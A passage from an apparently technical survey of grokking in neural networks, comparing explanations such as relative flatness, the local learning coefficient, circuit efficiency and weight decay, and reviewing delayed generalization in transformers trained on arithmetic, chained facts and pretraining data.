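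In a two-layer transformer that learned modular arithmetic, κ stayed high during memorization and dropped sharply near the start of generalization. In neural collapse, the features of all examples with the same answer gather at one point, and these points spread out evenly. The transformer's features began to cluster during memorization, so κ, the measure of relative flatness, was the better marker of when the network generalized.

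However, κ can also be low just because the network is confident in its answers. The sum in the formula is 0.5 if the network divides its probability equally between two answers, but only 0.02 if it gives one of them 99%. As the logits grow, this sum shrinks exponentially, much faster than ‖W‖² grows. Han and colleagues use this fact to prove that neural collapse leads to relative flatness if the last layer's weights keep growing. But memorizing networks also enlarge their logits, so they can become flat by this measure too. The theory behind relative flatness rules this out by assuming that the training features represent unseen data well, but in modular addition, how a network acquires such features is a large part of what a theory of grokking has to explain.

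A separate theory concerns how a network might reach flat solutions. According to Bertolotti and Cazzola, Kozyrev describes minibatch training as a random walk among the weights that fit the training data, one that tends to drift towards flatter regions. Each new training example rules out some of these weights but none of the generalizing ones, which would explain why the delay is shorter with more data. Grokking also occurs in full-batch training, which is evidence against this theory.

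### The local learning coefficient

Singular learning theory, a branch of Bayesian statistics, replaces curvature with volume. Around a given solution, let V(ε) be the volume of weights whose loss is within ε of the minimum. Apart from a logarithmic factor, it shrinks as

V(ε) ≈ c · ε^λ

when ε approaches zero. The exponent λ is the local learning coefficient. For a single weight w with the loss w², the loss stays below ε while |w| is below ε^(1/2), so λ is 1/2. With the loss w⁴, λ is 1/4. A weight that doesn't affect the loss adds nothing. A low λ therefore means that many nearby settings of the weights are almost equally good.

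In Bayesian statistics, the probability of a solution depends on this volume. If two solutions have the same training loss on n examples, their probabilities are roughly proportional to n^(−λ). With 1,000 examples, lowering λ by 2 makes a solution about a million times more probable.

Cullen, Estan-Ruiz and colleagues (2026), in *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory*, propose that grokking is a move from a memorizing solution with a high λ to a generalizing solution with a lower one. They trained two-layer networks with squaring neurons on addition modulo 53, using 100 random starts. Their estimate of λ, made from the training data alone, rose to a peak and then declined while test accuracy increased sharply.

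Cullen and colleagues' formulas give weaker support for a fall in λ. For this network, with 1,024 hidden neurons, they put λ at no more than about 27,000 for the memorizing solution and about 81,000 for the generalizing one, but a fall would require the generalizing value to be lower. The two values aren't directly comparable, because the first treats the hidden weights as fixed. The second is also lower if the trained network effectively uses fewer neurons, as Cullen and colleagues note, but it would have to use fewer than about a third of them to reverse the order. The evidence for a fall in λ therefore comes from the measured curves.

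The same runs show that λ and flatness are not interchangeable. λ and the trace of the Hessian moved together until the network generalized. After that, λ kept falling while the trace rose, so the network became sharper without losing accuracy. The final λ also increased in proportion to the number of hidden neurons, although networks of every width learned the same addition table, so λ is a property of a particular network's weights more than of the function the network computes.

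Cullen and colleagues acknowledge that the theory ranks solutions but doesn't describe how gradient descent moves between them, so it can't predict the grokking delay. In *Using physics-inspired Singular Learning Theory to understand grokking & other phase transitions*, Lakkapragada (2025) tested a possible addition from chemistry, the rule that a reaction's rate falls exponentially with the energy barrier it has to cross. The experiments covered a network that groks modular arithmetic and other kinds of network, and some of the results departed from theory.

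*Biologically Inspired Mechanisms for Facilitating Grokking in Multilayer Perceptrons* summarizes work by Zhang and colleagues (2025), who estimated how many settings of the weights give each combination of training loss and test accuracy. They argue that networks relax towards the more numerous generalizing settings without crossing an entropy barrier. This conflicts with Rubin and colleagues' theory that grokking resembles the condensation of a vapour.

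### Changing complexity and flatness directly

A measure that falls when a network generalizes may be a cause or a consequence of generalization. To find out which, researchers have to change the measure and see whether the delay before generalization changes too.

DeMoss and colleagues penalized complexity through the strengths of the independent directions in each weight matrix. If σ_i is a direction's share of the total strength, the penalty is proportional to the entropy

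H = −Σ_i σ_i log σ_i,

and exp(H) is the effective number of directions. Four equally strong directions give 4, while shares of 97%, 1%, 1% and 1% give about 1.2. Networks trained with this penalty grokked and ended up more compressible than those trained with weight decay alone. But the method also added noise to the weights and kept a weight decay of 1, which was enough to produce grokking by itself. The experiment shows that the penalty produces simpler networks, but not that the fall in complexity causes generalization.

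Walker and colleagues shortened the grokking delay on MNIST by penalizing the network's sensitivity to its inputs. This comes closer to a test of local complexity, because the penalty makes the network smoother around its training data.

Han and colleagues ran the most direct tests. They first trained ResNet18 on CIFAR-10 with a loss term that rewarded spreading out the features of each class. Neural collapse did not develop, but test accuracy was unaffected, so generalization does not require collapse, at least in this network.

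They then rewarded *sharp* solutions, which kept test accuracy low. When they removed the reward at epoch 200, test accuracy rose steeply. The procedure had delayed generalization in a task that normally shows no delay. An image transformer trained on 100 ImageNet classes behaved similarly, as did two small language models that classified film reviews.

| | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet, 100 classes |
|---|---|---|
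| κ just before removing the reward | 2,210 | 22,213 |
| κ at the end of training | 1.9 | 313 |
| Best test accuracy without the reward | about 78% | about 43% |
| Test accuracy with the reward throughout | about 60% | about 38% |

These results show that a term rewarding sharpness can delay generalization. They are weaker evidence that flatness is necessary, because the sharp networks still performed far above chance. The term also rewards uncertain predictions and large weights, so it changed more than sharpness. When Han and colleagues removed the term, they also stopped normalizing the features and applied standard regularization, and these changes may have contributed to the recovery.

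They measured only the timing on modular arithmetic. They leave open whether their artificial delays have the same mechanism as ordinary grokking. They also note that encouraging flatness does not substantially improve generalization.

### Anti-grokking

Hari Prakash and Charles Martin found networks that generalized but stopped doing so late in training, although the training data had not changed. They reported this first in *Grokking and Generalization Collapse* (2025) and then in *Late-Stage Generalization Collapse in Grokking*, and they call it anti-grokking. If training ends in a simple solution, these networks should have continued to generalize.

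The paper's main example is a fully connected network trained on 1,000 MNIST digits, with starting weights eight times the usual size and no weight decay. Test accuracy peaked around step 1,000,000 and fell to about 50% by step 10,000,000, while training accuracy remained perfect. The paper describes this as a return to chance, but chance is 10% for ten digits. With a weight decay of 0.01, test accuracy dropped only very slightly. A transformer trained on modular addition also lost its ability to generalize.

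The clearest sign of the collapse was what Prakash and Martin call correlation traps. They randomly shuffled the entries of a weight matrix, which should destroy any learned pattern, and calculated the spectrum of the shuffled matrix. For ordinary random entries, the values in the spectrum fall within a known range. A trap is a value far outside that range, which means that the entries themselves are unusual, for example because their average is far from zero. The MNIST network had no traps before or at its peak accuracy, but after the collapse its first layer had between seven and eight on average. Some traps corresponded to patterns shaped like individual digits, a sign that the network had memorized training images.

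Any account based on simplicity has to explain why a network would leave a simple solution that fits the data. Weight decay may provide the preference for simplicity, so that without it nothing keeps the network at the simple solution. The MNIST results fit this explanation, but are harder to reconcile with the idea that gradient descent favours simple solutions by itself, which several theories depend on to explain grokking without weight decay.

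Another possibility is that the late solution is simple in a way that doesn't suit the task, as in the misgrokking experiment of Lyu and colleagues.

The collapse is also a good test of the measures, since a measure that tracks generalization should rise again when test accuracy falls. Prakash and Martin tried approximate local circuit complexity, which is based on how much the outputs change when 10% of the weights are set to zero. It barely changed and gave no warning of the collapse. They did not measure compressed size, relative flatness or the local learning coefficient.

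## Delayed generalization in image and language models

Most of the evidence so far comes from small networks trained repeatedly on the same few thousand examples. By contrast, a large language model sees most passages only once or a few times during pretraining, the main stage of training, when it predicts the next token (a word or part of a word) in a huge collection of text. It does not go through a long period of getting every training example right while failing on the test data. It also has no natural test set, because researchers judge it on tasks, such as mathematics questions, that differ from the text it trained on.

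Image networks train on repeated data, but they rarely generalize late. Liu and colleagues had to enlarge the starting weights to produce a delay on MNIST. In larger image networks, Humayun and colleagues found that robustness to altered images, rather than test accuracy, improved late. Jeffares and van der Schaar (2025) write in *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* that known studies of non-algorithmic data either enlarged the starting weights or found ordinary generalization. Language models provide more cases, but most of these count as grokking only if the word is given a different meaning.

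### Sentence structure

Murty, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking of Hierarchical Structure in Vanilla Transformers*, trained transformers on artificial data that fit two rules. One task was to turn statements into questions. To turn "the child can sing" into "can the child sing?", a network can move either the first auxiliary verb or the auxiliary of the main clause. The rules give different results for "the child who can sing will leave", where the question should begin with "will". Only a network that has learned the second rule, which depends on sentence structure, passes a test made of such cases. The other tasks were to change the tense of verbs and to close nested brackets.

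The networks soon reached high accuracy on unseen examples with familiar structures, but their accuracy on new structures kept rising long afterwards. On the two sentence tasks, it reached a mean of about 80%, compared with less than 20% in earlier studies. Murty and colleagues attribute the earlier failures partly to stopping training too soon, and call the late improvement structural grokking.

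A network that handles unseen sentences of a familiar kind has already learned more than its training examples. The delay here therefore separates an easier kind of generalization from a harder one, although it has been described as a shift from memorization to generalization. The improvement was also gradual.

Unlike most studies of language models, this one compared rival explanations. The weight norm per layer grew in networks of every depth, and so did the concentration of attention on a few symbols. Both were highest in shallow networks, which never learned the structural rule. A third measure, tree-structuredness, records how closely one can approximate a network's computation by combining words along the branches of a tree. It was highest in networks of intermediate depth, which generalized most often.

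This is evidence against using the norm alone to predict which networks generalize. It doesn't show that tree-like computation causes generalization, because Murty and colleagues compared networks of different depths without changing tree-structuredness directly. Even the networks that failed to generalize developed trees close to the correct grammar. Murty and colleagues also didn't vary the amount of training data, so their results can't show whether there is a critical dataset size.

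### Chaining two facts

Wang, Yue and colleagues (2024), in *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners*, came closer to the original experiments. They trained an eight-layer transformer on two kinds of invented facts. Atomic facts resemble "Barack's wife is Michelle" and "Michelle was born in 1964". An inferred fact combines two atomic facts, as in "Barack's wife was born in 1964". The network had to answer without writing out the intermediate step.

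There were 2,000 entities with 20 atomic facts each, all of which occurred in training. The researchers reserved 5% of these facts and never used them in a training chain. They could then test the network on two kinds of unseen chain:

- **In-distribution:** chains of facts that the network had seen in other chains.
- **Out-of-distribution:** chains of reserved facts, which the network had seen only on their own.

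With 7.2 inferred facts per atomic fact, training accuracy exceeded 99% at about step 14,000. Accuracy on in-distribution chains had been at most 9.2% until then, and came close to 100% after about 50 times as many steps. Out-of-distribution accuracy did not improve even after 2 million steps.

Wang and colleagues looked for the circuit with two methods. The logit lens shows which word a signal inside the network would produce if it were the final output. Causal tracing replaces one internal signal with the corresponding signal from a run on a different question to see whether the answer changes. In the generalizing network, the lower layers retrieved the first fact and passed on the linking entity, Michelle in the example, which the upper layers used to retrieve the second fact. The linking entity was present before the network generalized, but it had little effect on the answer until the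 network learned the second step.

This circuit explains the failure on reserved facts. The upper layers need their own copy of any fact they retrieve, and training doesn't reward storing a fact there if it never occurs as a second step. In a second task, the network compared two entities, for instance by age. It again generalized late, but it also succeeded on reserved facts. It retrieved both values in parallel in the lower layers, so one copy of each fact was enough.

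Wang and colleagues attribute the delay to circuit efficiency. A memorizing circuit has to store every atomic and inferred fact, or 8.2 facts per atomic fact in the main run, while the generalizing circuit needs at most two copies of each atomic fact. Stronger weight decay led to earlier generalization, as this explanation predicts. But theories based on shrinking weights or on the change from lazy to rich training predict the same result, and the study didn't compare them. It also used the number of stored facts as a proxy for efficiency, without measuring the norm each circuit needs to produce a given logit.

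### The ratio of inferred to atomic facts

Wang and colleagues tested one part of the earlier theory, the critical dataset size. Raising the ratio of inferred to atomic facts shortened the delay, and at a ratio of 18 the network reached 96.7% test accuracy before it had finished fitting the training data. Adding entities at a fixed ratio enlarged the dataset but barely changed the gap between the training and test curves, measured in passes through the data. They conclude that the distribution of the data matters, not its size.

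The contradiction with earlier work is smaller than it looks. Each non-reserved fact can be followed by about 19 others, so the ratio can't exceed about 19. The network therefore trains on about 38% of the possible chains at a ratio of 7.2, and about 95% at a ratio of 18. In modular addition with a fixed prime, adding examples always fills a larger share of the table, so the effects of size and share can't be separated. Adding entities makes it possible to separate them, but it also gives the generalizing circuit more facts to store, so the parameter norm that each circuit needs grows with the dataset. The result fits circuit efficiency, but it rules out any fixed number of examples as a threshold for tasks of different sizes.

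### What a late rise in accuracy can hide

Wang and colleagues found that letting layers share weights helped, as would be expected if the upper layers fail because they lack copies of the facts. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) reports a related remedy, a looped transformer that passes its signals through the same layers repeatedly. This model did not reach perfect accuracy on out-of-distribution chains, whereas earlier work had come close to 100% by training networks to write out the intermediate step.

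He, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Is Grokking Worthwhile?*, used transformers with shared weights to test whether late generalization always produces the same circuit. In their main run, the network fitted its training data by about step 100,000 and learned to recover the linking entity for reserved facts over the next 200,000 steps. Its answers became reliable only after a million steps. With added training chains that used the reserved facts in both positions, the same circuit formed within 300,000 steps.

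When He and colleagues added chains with the reserved facts only in the second position, the accuracy curve still looked like grokking, but the network did not reach the correct answers by correctly recovering the linking entity. They call this "fake grokking". It is a reason not to infer a mechanism from an accuracy curve, although they found it with only one way of adding data and one type of network.

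The researchers also taught the trained networks 2,000 new facts. A network with the intended circuit could immediately use a new fact as the first step of a chain, but not as the second. So a network that has generalized almost perfectly on its original task may still have learned something narrower than a general rule for chaining facts.

The facts in those experiments are all invented. *Grokking in the Wild* (2025) extends the approach to 2WikiMultiHopQA, a collection of factual questions that require several steps, and concludes that grokking is not confined to "contrived toy datasets". The experiment required augmented data, however, so the result doesn't show that networks grok on such text without augmentation.

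### Memorization during pretraining

In *Grokking in LLM Pretraining?* (published at the ICLR conference in 2026 as *Grokking in Pretraining?*), Li, Fan and Zhou (2025) looked for grokking in the pretraining of OLMoE, a seven-billion-parameter language model. They examined ten checkpoints (copies of the model saved at different points in training) in four domains: mathematics, code, common sense and specialist knowledge.

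Li and colleagues counted a training passage as memorized from the first checkpoint at which its loss was low and stayed close to its final value. To measure generalization, they briefly fine-tuned each checkpoint to follow instructions and tested it on standard benchmarks. The model memorized different passages at different times, and its benchmark performance began to improve steadily only after it had memorized enough of them. They then grouped passages by when the model memorized them, grouped benchmark questions by when the model's answers became consistently correct, and matched the groups by the similarity of their texts. In the matched groups that they present, accuracy rose sharply after the training loss had levelled off. They call this local grokking and acknowledge that they did not find a delayed jump that happened across most of the data at once.

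Part of the pattern results from the grouping itself. If a group contains only questions that the model starts answering correctly at a given time, accuracy on that group must rise sharply at that time. The length of the delay then depends on which passages the researchers match with the questions.

The meaning of "memorized" has also changed. In a single pass through the data, a model can reach low loss on a passage before it has seen it. Li and colleagues acknowledge that earlier studies might call this generalization. The delay they report may therefore be between predicting text well and succeeding on another task, without a memorizing solution like the one found in modular addition.

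### Routes through a mixture of experts

Li and colleagues used the design of OLMoE to explain the delay. Each layer contains many small subnetworks, called experts, and a router chooses a few of them for each token. A passage's pathway is the sequence of experts that receive most of the routing weight in each layer. Li and colleagues compared the pathways of two passages by counting the insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one into the other. They also measured how smoothly a single passage's routing changes from layer to layer.

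Early in pretraining, nearly all passages took the same route. The routes diverged as the model memorized passages, then grew more similar again after the loss had levelled off. Li and colleagues interpret this later convergence as a sign that the model had found structure shared by related passages. Across the four domains, the distance between routes correlated with benchmark accuracy at −0.93 to −0.98, while the correlation for training loss ranged from −0.07 to 0.79.

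These figures come from fewer than a dozen checkpoints, taken while accuracy was already rising. Almost any quantity that changes steadily over that period would correlate strongly with accuracy. Li and colleagues compared their measures with training and validation loss, but not with the weight norm or any other quantity from a rival explanation.

The paper also proves an upper bound on test error for a one-layer model, and the bound falls as the routing gets simpler. The proof assumes the neural tangent kernel regime, in which the kernel stays fixed during training. The bound can be used to compare models with simple and complicated routing, but it doesn't explain how training would turn one into the other.

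Muckatira, Shivagunde and colleagues (2026) object in *A Pre-Training Analogue of Grokking in Language Models* that the fine-tuning makes it unclear whether pretraining alone produced the pattern. They also criticize Li and colleagues for defining grokking by training loss without a validation split.

### Grammar in the first 2,000 steps

Muckatira and colleagues created a substitute for this split. They trained language models with 35, 60 and 130 million parameters on ordinary web text for 2,000 steps, then tested them on pairs of sentences such as "Raymond is selling this sketch" and "Raymond is selling this sketches". A model passed if it gave the grammatical sentence a higher probability. A pair counted as exposed if its critical phrase, here "this sketch" or "this sketches", occurred word for word in the training text, and as unexposed otherwise.

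In five types of grammatical construction, the 60-million-parameter model reached 80% accuracy on exposed pairs 100 to 900 steps before it did so on unexposed ones. To check whether any split of the pairs would produce such a lag, the researchers made 1,000 random splits of the same sizes for each construction in each run. In most runs, the observed lag was significantly longer than the lags from the random splits. In most of the constructions, the difference in log-probability between the two sentences in a pair also generally grew over the same steps, so the rise in accuracy is not just an effect of scoring each answer as right or wrong.

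The random divisions don't control for how common the words are. Phrases that occur in the training text probably contain more familiar words, which could make the exposed pairs easier even without memorization of the phrases. A pair also counts as exposed if its phrase occurs anywhere in the 2,000 steps, even if it first occurs after the model has reached 80%. The researchers started with 67 sets of sentence pairs and excluded those that the model learned too early or not at all, so the five constructions don't show how common the lag is.

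The word "analogue" in the title fits because the model may have seen the same grammatical rule in many other sentences and never had perfect training accuracy on the pairs. Muckatira and colleagues also found that the differences between the model's representations of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences spread over more independent directions after it generalized, whereas other studies had found that representations become more compressed. Muckatira and colleagues did not test which explanation of grokking could account for the lag.

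### Larger networks on small tasks

Models trained on natural text are usually large, which makes the effects of the text and the model's size hard to separate. In *Small Enough to Know Everything*, Ootani (2026) changed only the size of the network. Ootani fixed the predictions in advance, then trained transformers with 12,000, one million and 50 million parameters on arithmetic tables of 100 cells.

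At all three sizes, no network significantly exceeded the accuracy that the training cells made possible, and generalization came later when the two inputs used more strongly conflicting codes for the digits. The effect of weight decay depended more on size. With a weight decay of 0.01, ten of twelve networks generalized at the smallest size, eight at the middle size and one at the largest. With 0.1 or 0.3, all the networks generalized.

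Ootani suggests that the training runs may have been too short for such weak decay, as theories based on slowly shrinking weights would predict. But decay alone takes the same time to shrink the weights at every network size, so that time can't explain the drop from ten networks to one. A formula for the delay fitted to a small network may therefore fail for a larger one, even on the same task.

Song and Ye found that the range of network sizes that consistently grok narrows as the prime in modular division grows. If harder tasks in general leave less room for grokking, this could help explain why researchers seldom see it on natural data, but that is a large extrapolation from primes below 200.

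### How far the word should stretch

Jeffares and van der Schaar point out that grokking never had a strict definition. Researchers tend to consider a curve more typical of grokking if the delay is longer, training accuracy is closer to perfect and the rise is more abrupt. Jeffares and van der Schaar consider grokking irrelevant to the training of frontier models and report that attempts to observe its standard form in realistic settings had failed. They mention the work of Murty and colleagues separately, as an extension of the original idea.

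The two studies of pretraining do not overturn this judgement, because both had to adapt the definition of grokking to find a delay. The work on chained facts meets the original definition but uses synthetic data. Jeffares and van der Schaar still think grokking is useful for testing broad theories of deep learning, and object mainly to explanations that apply only to grokking.

Grokking can also be defined by its cause. *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example* (2025) describes language models that kept improving on test problems after they had mastered the single problem they trained on. The paper tests whether this was grokking by removing weight decay, and concludes that it was not, because the improvement remained. By the same test, the division run of Power and colleagues would not count as grokking either, because it had no weight decay.

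## How the explanations fare against the same observations

Researchers usually tested an explanation on the kind of network that had suggested it. The table compares nine explanations on the same seven observations, using four marks:

- *Predicted*: the observation follows from the proposed cause.
- *Compatible*: the explanation allows the observation, sometimes with an extra assumption.
- *Contradicted*: the observation conflicts with the proposed cause, usually because models grok when that cause is absent. The explanation then can't be general, but may still be right for other networks.
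- *Silent*: the explanation has no bearing on the observation.

| Explanation | No weight decay | Growing norm | Squared error | Plain gradient descent | Linear models | Effect of dataset size | Relapse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shrinking weights | compatible | contradicted | compatible | compatible | compatible | compatible | silent |
| Orderly embeddings | compatible | compatible | compatible | compatible | silent | predicted | contradicted |
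| Fourier circuit and cleanup | contradicted | compatible | compatible | compatible | silent | silent | silent |
| Circuit efficiency | compatible | compatible | compatible | compatible | contradicted | predicted | predicted on less data, contradicted on the same data |
| Lazy to rich training | predicted | compatible | predicted | predicted | contradicted | predicted | compatible |
| Slingshots | predicted | predicted | contradicted | contradicted | contradicted | silent | silent |
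| Softmax collapse | compatible | compatible | contradicted | compatible | contradicted | compatible | silent |
| Statistics of linear models | predicted | predicted | predicted | predicted | predicted | predicted | silent |
| Falling complexity | compatible | compatible | compatible | compatible | compatible | compatible | compatible |

The linear models have the best row in the table, but that row combines several models, none of which produces all six results. For example, ridge regression needs weight decay, and the regression of Levi and colleagues has a test loss that never rises. The columns also leave out feature learning, which accounted for most of the delay in the GrokTransfer experiments.

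The falling-complexity explanation doesn't specify what pushes a network towards simplicity or which measure of simplicity counts. It is compatible with any result, so these observations hardly test it.

### The disputed cells

Kumar and colleagues count the growing norms of their networks as evidence against circuit efficiency. The table rates the theory "compatible" with this observation because it allows a network's norm to grow during generalization if its logits grow too. The explanation based on shrinking weights doesn't allow for this. Bertolotti and Cazzola add a case that is especially hard to reconcile with that explanation, Golechha's observation of grokking under negative regularization, which pushes the weights away from zero.

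Gromov found that the Fourier circuit can also form without weight decay, and He and colleagues found that it can form while the norm grows. These results conflict with the proposed cleanup but not with the algorithm itself.

One could describe Beck and colleagues' linear classifier as a competition between two circuits, since the informative weight has to outgrow the weights on the noise. This description doesn't fit Levi and colleagues' regression, because it has no memorizing solution.

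Relapse can occur after the training set is reduced or while the data stays the same. Circuit efficiency predicts relapse on a smaller training set, while the theory of orderly embeddings predicts none. Orderly embeddings also aren't enough for a network to generalize, since Bertolotti and Cazzola report that Pearce and colleagues found networks that had them and still failed. Relapse on unchanged data is harder to explain. One possibility is the misgrokking described by Lyu and colleagues, in which a network moves from a solution that generalizes to a rich one that doesn't, but in modular addition the rich solution is the one that generalizes.

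### Is weight decay necessary?

Bertolotti and Cazzola list eight papers that found weight decay unnecessary and three that found it necessary. The count does little to settle whether weight decay is necessary, because it leaves out the division run of Power and colleagues and its repetition by Thilak and colleagues, both without weight decay. It also includes *Omnigrok* among the three, although the molecule networks in that paper generalized late without weight decay.

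Part of the disagreement is about what "grokking" means. In the forum dialogue *Grokking, memorization, and generalization*, Kaarel and Dmitry discuss the claim that modular addition needs explicit regularization, which Dmitry calls a "persistent myth". But he uses "grokking" for any sudden improvement on unseen examples, and in most of the networks he studied this came well before training accuracy passed 50%. Those networks generalized without a delay, so they can't show whether delayed generalization needs weight decay. On that question, he cites Gromov, and Thilak and colleagues.

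The remaining conflicts are easier to understand when one sorts the runs without weight decay by loss function and optimizer:

| Experiment | Loss | Optimizer | Late generalization |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power and colleagues, division | cross-entropy | Adam | yes |
| Thilak and colleagues, division | cross-entropy | Adam with a small ε | yes |
| Thilak and colleagues, division | cross-entropy | SGD with momentum | no, in 1.5 million steps |
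| Nanda and colleagues, addition | cross-entropy | AdamW | no |
| Gromov, addition | squared error | plain gradient descent | yes |
| Kumar and colleagues, polynomial | squared error | plain gradient descent | yes |

After memorization, the remaining error can keep changing the features if the loss is squared error. With cross-entropy, the gradient nearly vanishes, which almost stops SGD but not Adam. But the loss function alone doesn't determine whether a network needs weight decay to grok. Tian's networks needed it under squared error, and the deeper networks of Prieto and colleagues apparently did too.

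Numerical precision may explain why Nanda and colleagues' transformers did not grok without weight decay, while the division run did. Nanda and colleagues suppressed loss spikes by computing the loss at higher precision. If they also did this in their run without weight decay, that run had no slingshots to restart learning. This is only a conjecture, because the two experiments also differed in task, batch size and amount of data. In Prieto and colleagues' networks, however, higher precision helped grokking.

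Rounding can change single results without changing the overall pattern. Ootani (2026), in *Grokking Is Conditional and Fragile*, trained a transformer with about 12,000 weights on small arithmetic tasks. Changing only the number of processor threads, which alters the order of additions and so the rounding, changed whether the network generalized for 49 of 300 random starts. Moving from a CPU to a GPU changed it for 19 of 100. The share of networks that generalized did not change detectably in either comparison. A disagreement between two single runs may therefore reflect only rounding. Ootani had drawn three conclusions from single runs, and none held when more random starts were added.

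The number of training steps explains many of the reported failures at low weight decay. *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking* varied weight decay in a four-layer fully connected network that learned addition modulo 97. It ran each setting from three random starts for 400,000 steps.

| Weight decay | Networks that generalized | Mean delay in steps | Delay × weight decay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.00001 | 0 of 3 | – | – |
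| 0.00005 | 1 of 3 | 388,000 | 19 |
| 0.0001 | 3 of 3 | 220,000 | 22 |
| 0.0005 | 3 of 3 | 45,333 | 23 |
| 0.001 | 3 of 3 | 25,333 | 25 |
| 0.002 | 0 of 3, none memorized | – | – |

The paper concludes that too little weight decay prevents generalization, but its runs are better evidence that too little weight decay delays it. The product in the last column is nearly constant, which implies a delay of about two million steps at a weight decay of 0.00001, five times the limit. A transformer in the same study took about 203,000 steps to generalize at a weight decay of 0.1 and failed to generalize at 0.01, where the same relation would also give a delay of about two million steps.

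None of them had zero weight decay, where the relation gives an infinite delay. Some networks grok without weight decay, so something else must cause grokking in them, perhaps the remaining error under squared error or Adam's enlarged steps under cross-entropy. Weight decay is therefore not always necessary for grokking, but in practice it often is when a network trains on a small dataset with cross-entropy. Determining exactly when it is necessary would require varying the loss, optimizer, precision and number of steps together in one network, which nobody has done.

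### One formula for three explanations

An inverse relation between delay and weight decay doesn't identify the cause of the delay, because three explanations predict it. Kim (2026), in *Grokking on the Weight-Decay Clock*, derived the version for linear models trained with momentum. As in the ridge regression of Xu, Vardi and Safran, the delay is the time that weight decay takes to remove the random starting weights that the training data leave undetermined. It is about

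(1 − β)/(ηλ) · ln(s/ε),

where β is the momentum, η the learning rate, λ the weight decay, s the starting size of this part of the weights, and ε the size at which it stops mattering. Without momentum, the three formulas are:

| Explanation | What has to shrink | Delay in steps |
|---|---|---|
| Shrinking weights | the weight norm, from w₀ to w_c | ln(w₀/w_c) / (ηλ) |
| Lazy to rich training | the scale of the weights, from α to about 1 | ln(α) / (ηλ) |
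| Linear models | the part that the training data leave undetermined, from s to ε | ln(s/ε) / (ηλ) |

If the relevant quantity has to shrink tenfold and ηλ is 0.001, all three explanations give about 2,300 steps. In a modular addition experiment, Kim found the delay grew almost exactly in proportion to (1 − β)/(ηλ), with an exponent of 1.01. That result supports all three equally.

Changing one of the shrinking quantities by itself is more informative. Truong and colleagues ruled out a strict norm threshold by holding the norm constant. Kim proposes rescaling only the part of the weights that the training data don't determine, which leaves every training prediction unchanged. In an artificial linear model, this shifted the delay by the predicted logarithmic amount. This rescaling is harder in a network that learns features, because the undetermined directions change as the features do.

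Kim excludes several things from the theory: grokking without weight decay, the creation of features, the abrupt jump in accuracy and adaptive optimizers.

The experiments on logit size also fit two explanations. Kumar and colleagues multiplied a network's outputs by a constant and interpreted the longer delay as a longer lazy phase. Truong did the reverse, dividing the logits by a constant, and interpreted the shorter delay as the effect of smaller logits. Under cross-entropy, large outputs both weaken the gradient and let a network fit its data with smaller changes to its features. To separate these two effects, one would have to track the gradient and the kernel in the same runs.

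### Depth, architecture and activation

*A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking* also compared networks with two, four and eight layers, each trained on 1,882 sums, or 20% of the addition table. Four of the five two-layer networks generalized, as did three of the five eight-layer networks, but none of the five four-layer networks did. The eight-layer networks had normalization and shortcuts around their layers, and the paper concludes that deeper networks need this stabilization.

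In the paper's other experiments, the same four-layer network fails because the weight decay is too strong for it to memorize. With a quarter of the weight decay, three times the learning rate and twice the width, all five runs generalized. This suggests that the failure came from the settings more than the depth.

The comparison between architectures has a similar weakness. Fully connected networks used SGD and transformers used AdamW, so the optimizer changed along with the architecture. Mean delays were at first 45,600 steps for fully connected networks and 50,800 for transformers, a ratio of 1.11. After the researchers tuned the weight decay for each, the ratio rose to 1.90. The paper attributes the smaller initial gap to a poor setting for the transformer, but the transformer's mean delay was still 50,800 steps after tuning, and the ratio rose because the fully connected networks' delay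 fell.

The activation function made a larger difference. With light weight decay, networks with GELU, a smooth alternative to ReLU, took 45,600 steps on average, and ReLU networks took 196,800. Under stronger weight decay, no GELU network generalized, while two of five ReLU networks did.

These networks also seem to support a norm threshold. Five networks of the same width, with different architectures and activation functions, had similar average weight sizes when they generalized, but each was trained only once. By Kim's formula, weight decay alone would bring the ReLU network's weights down to the supposed threshold in about 15,000 steps, yet its delay was 180,000 steps. The training loss may have counteracted the shrinking for all that time. It seems at least as likely that the norm had levelled off long before the network generalized, in which case a similar final norm is weak evidence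 about the cause.

### A preregistered test

In a later study comparing three network sizes, Ootani fixed the predictions before training 360 networks, with 12 runs for most settings. A network counted as generalizing if its test accuracy reached 70% in two consecutive checks.

The first prediction was that no network would significantly exceed the accuracy its training examples made possible, and none did. Ootani withheld between zero and three complete rows of an addition table, which limited the expected test accuracy to 100%, 71%, 43% or 14%. Fewer networks generalized when the limit was lower, but this is nearly automatic, because a network limited to 43% can reach the 70% required to count as generalizing only by lucky guesses. Any explanation of grokking should be consistent with these limits, so the test doesn't help to choose between explanations.

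The second prediction is more useful. A transformer normally has one embedding for each symbol, wherever the symbol appears. Ootani made some symbols conflict, so that they stood for different numbers as the first and second input. With no conflicting symbols, all the networks generalized. When five of the ten symbols conflicted, seven of 12 small networks, two of 12 medium networks and none of the large networks generalized. The optimizer, weight decay and number of examples were the same in all these runs. Lowering the learning rate or tripling the training time got at most one of 12 large networks to generalize.

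If the delay depended only on the learning rate and weight decay, this difference would not appear. The result fits explanations in which the network first has to build a suitable representation. It would also fit circuit efficiency if conflicting codes make the generalizing circuit less efficient, but Ootani did not measure this.

The third prediction failed. Ootani's earlier study had found that the share of networks that generalized rose from 20% to 90% as weight decay increased, then fell to zero, and had taken this as support for *Omnigrok*. In the later study, the share never fell within the tested range, even at the original network size. Ootani attributes the difference to training from scratch instead of starting from a network trained on text. The later networks were also trained for at least ten times as many passes through the data, so the earlier decline may be partly due to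 training ending too soon.

In the earlier study, when networks trained on 2,000 of 10,000 possible inputs, all ten learned ab + cd modulo 8, but only four learned it modulo 10. Replacing the formula with (a + b)(c + d) barely changed these numbers. With 3,000 examples, nearly all the networks succeeded. The amount of data they needed therefore depended more on the number of possible answers than on the formula. Circuit efficiency predicts a threshold in dataset size, but not this pattern. Memorization was only slightly ahead of generalization in these networks, so the results are more about whether a network generalizes than about how long generalization is delayed.

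### Eleven hypotheses in one survey

Bertolotti and Cazzola's *A Survey on Grokking*, published in *ACM Computing Surveys* in June 2026, is the broadest comparison so far. They found 241 articles that cite the original paper and mention grokking in the title or abstract, and kept 45. They sort the explanations into eleven hypotheses and conclude that "no single mechanism fully explains the behavior".

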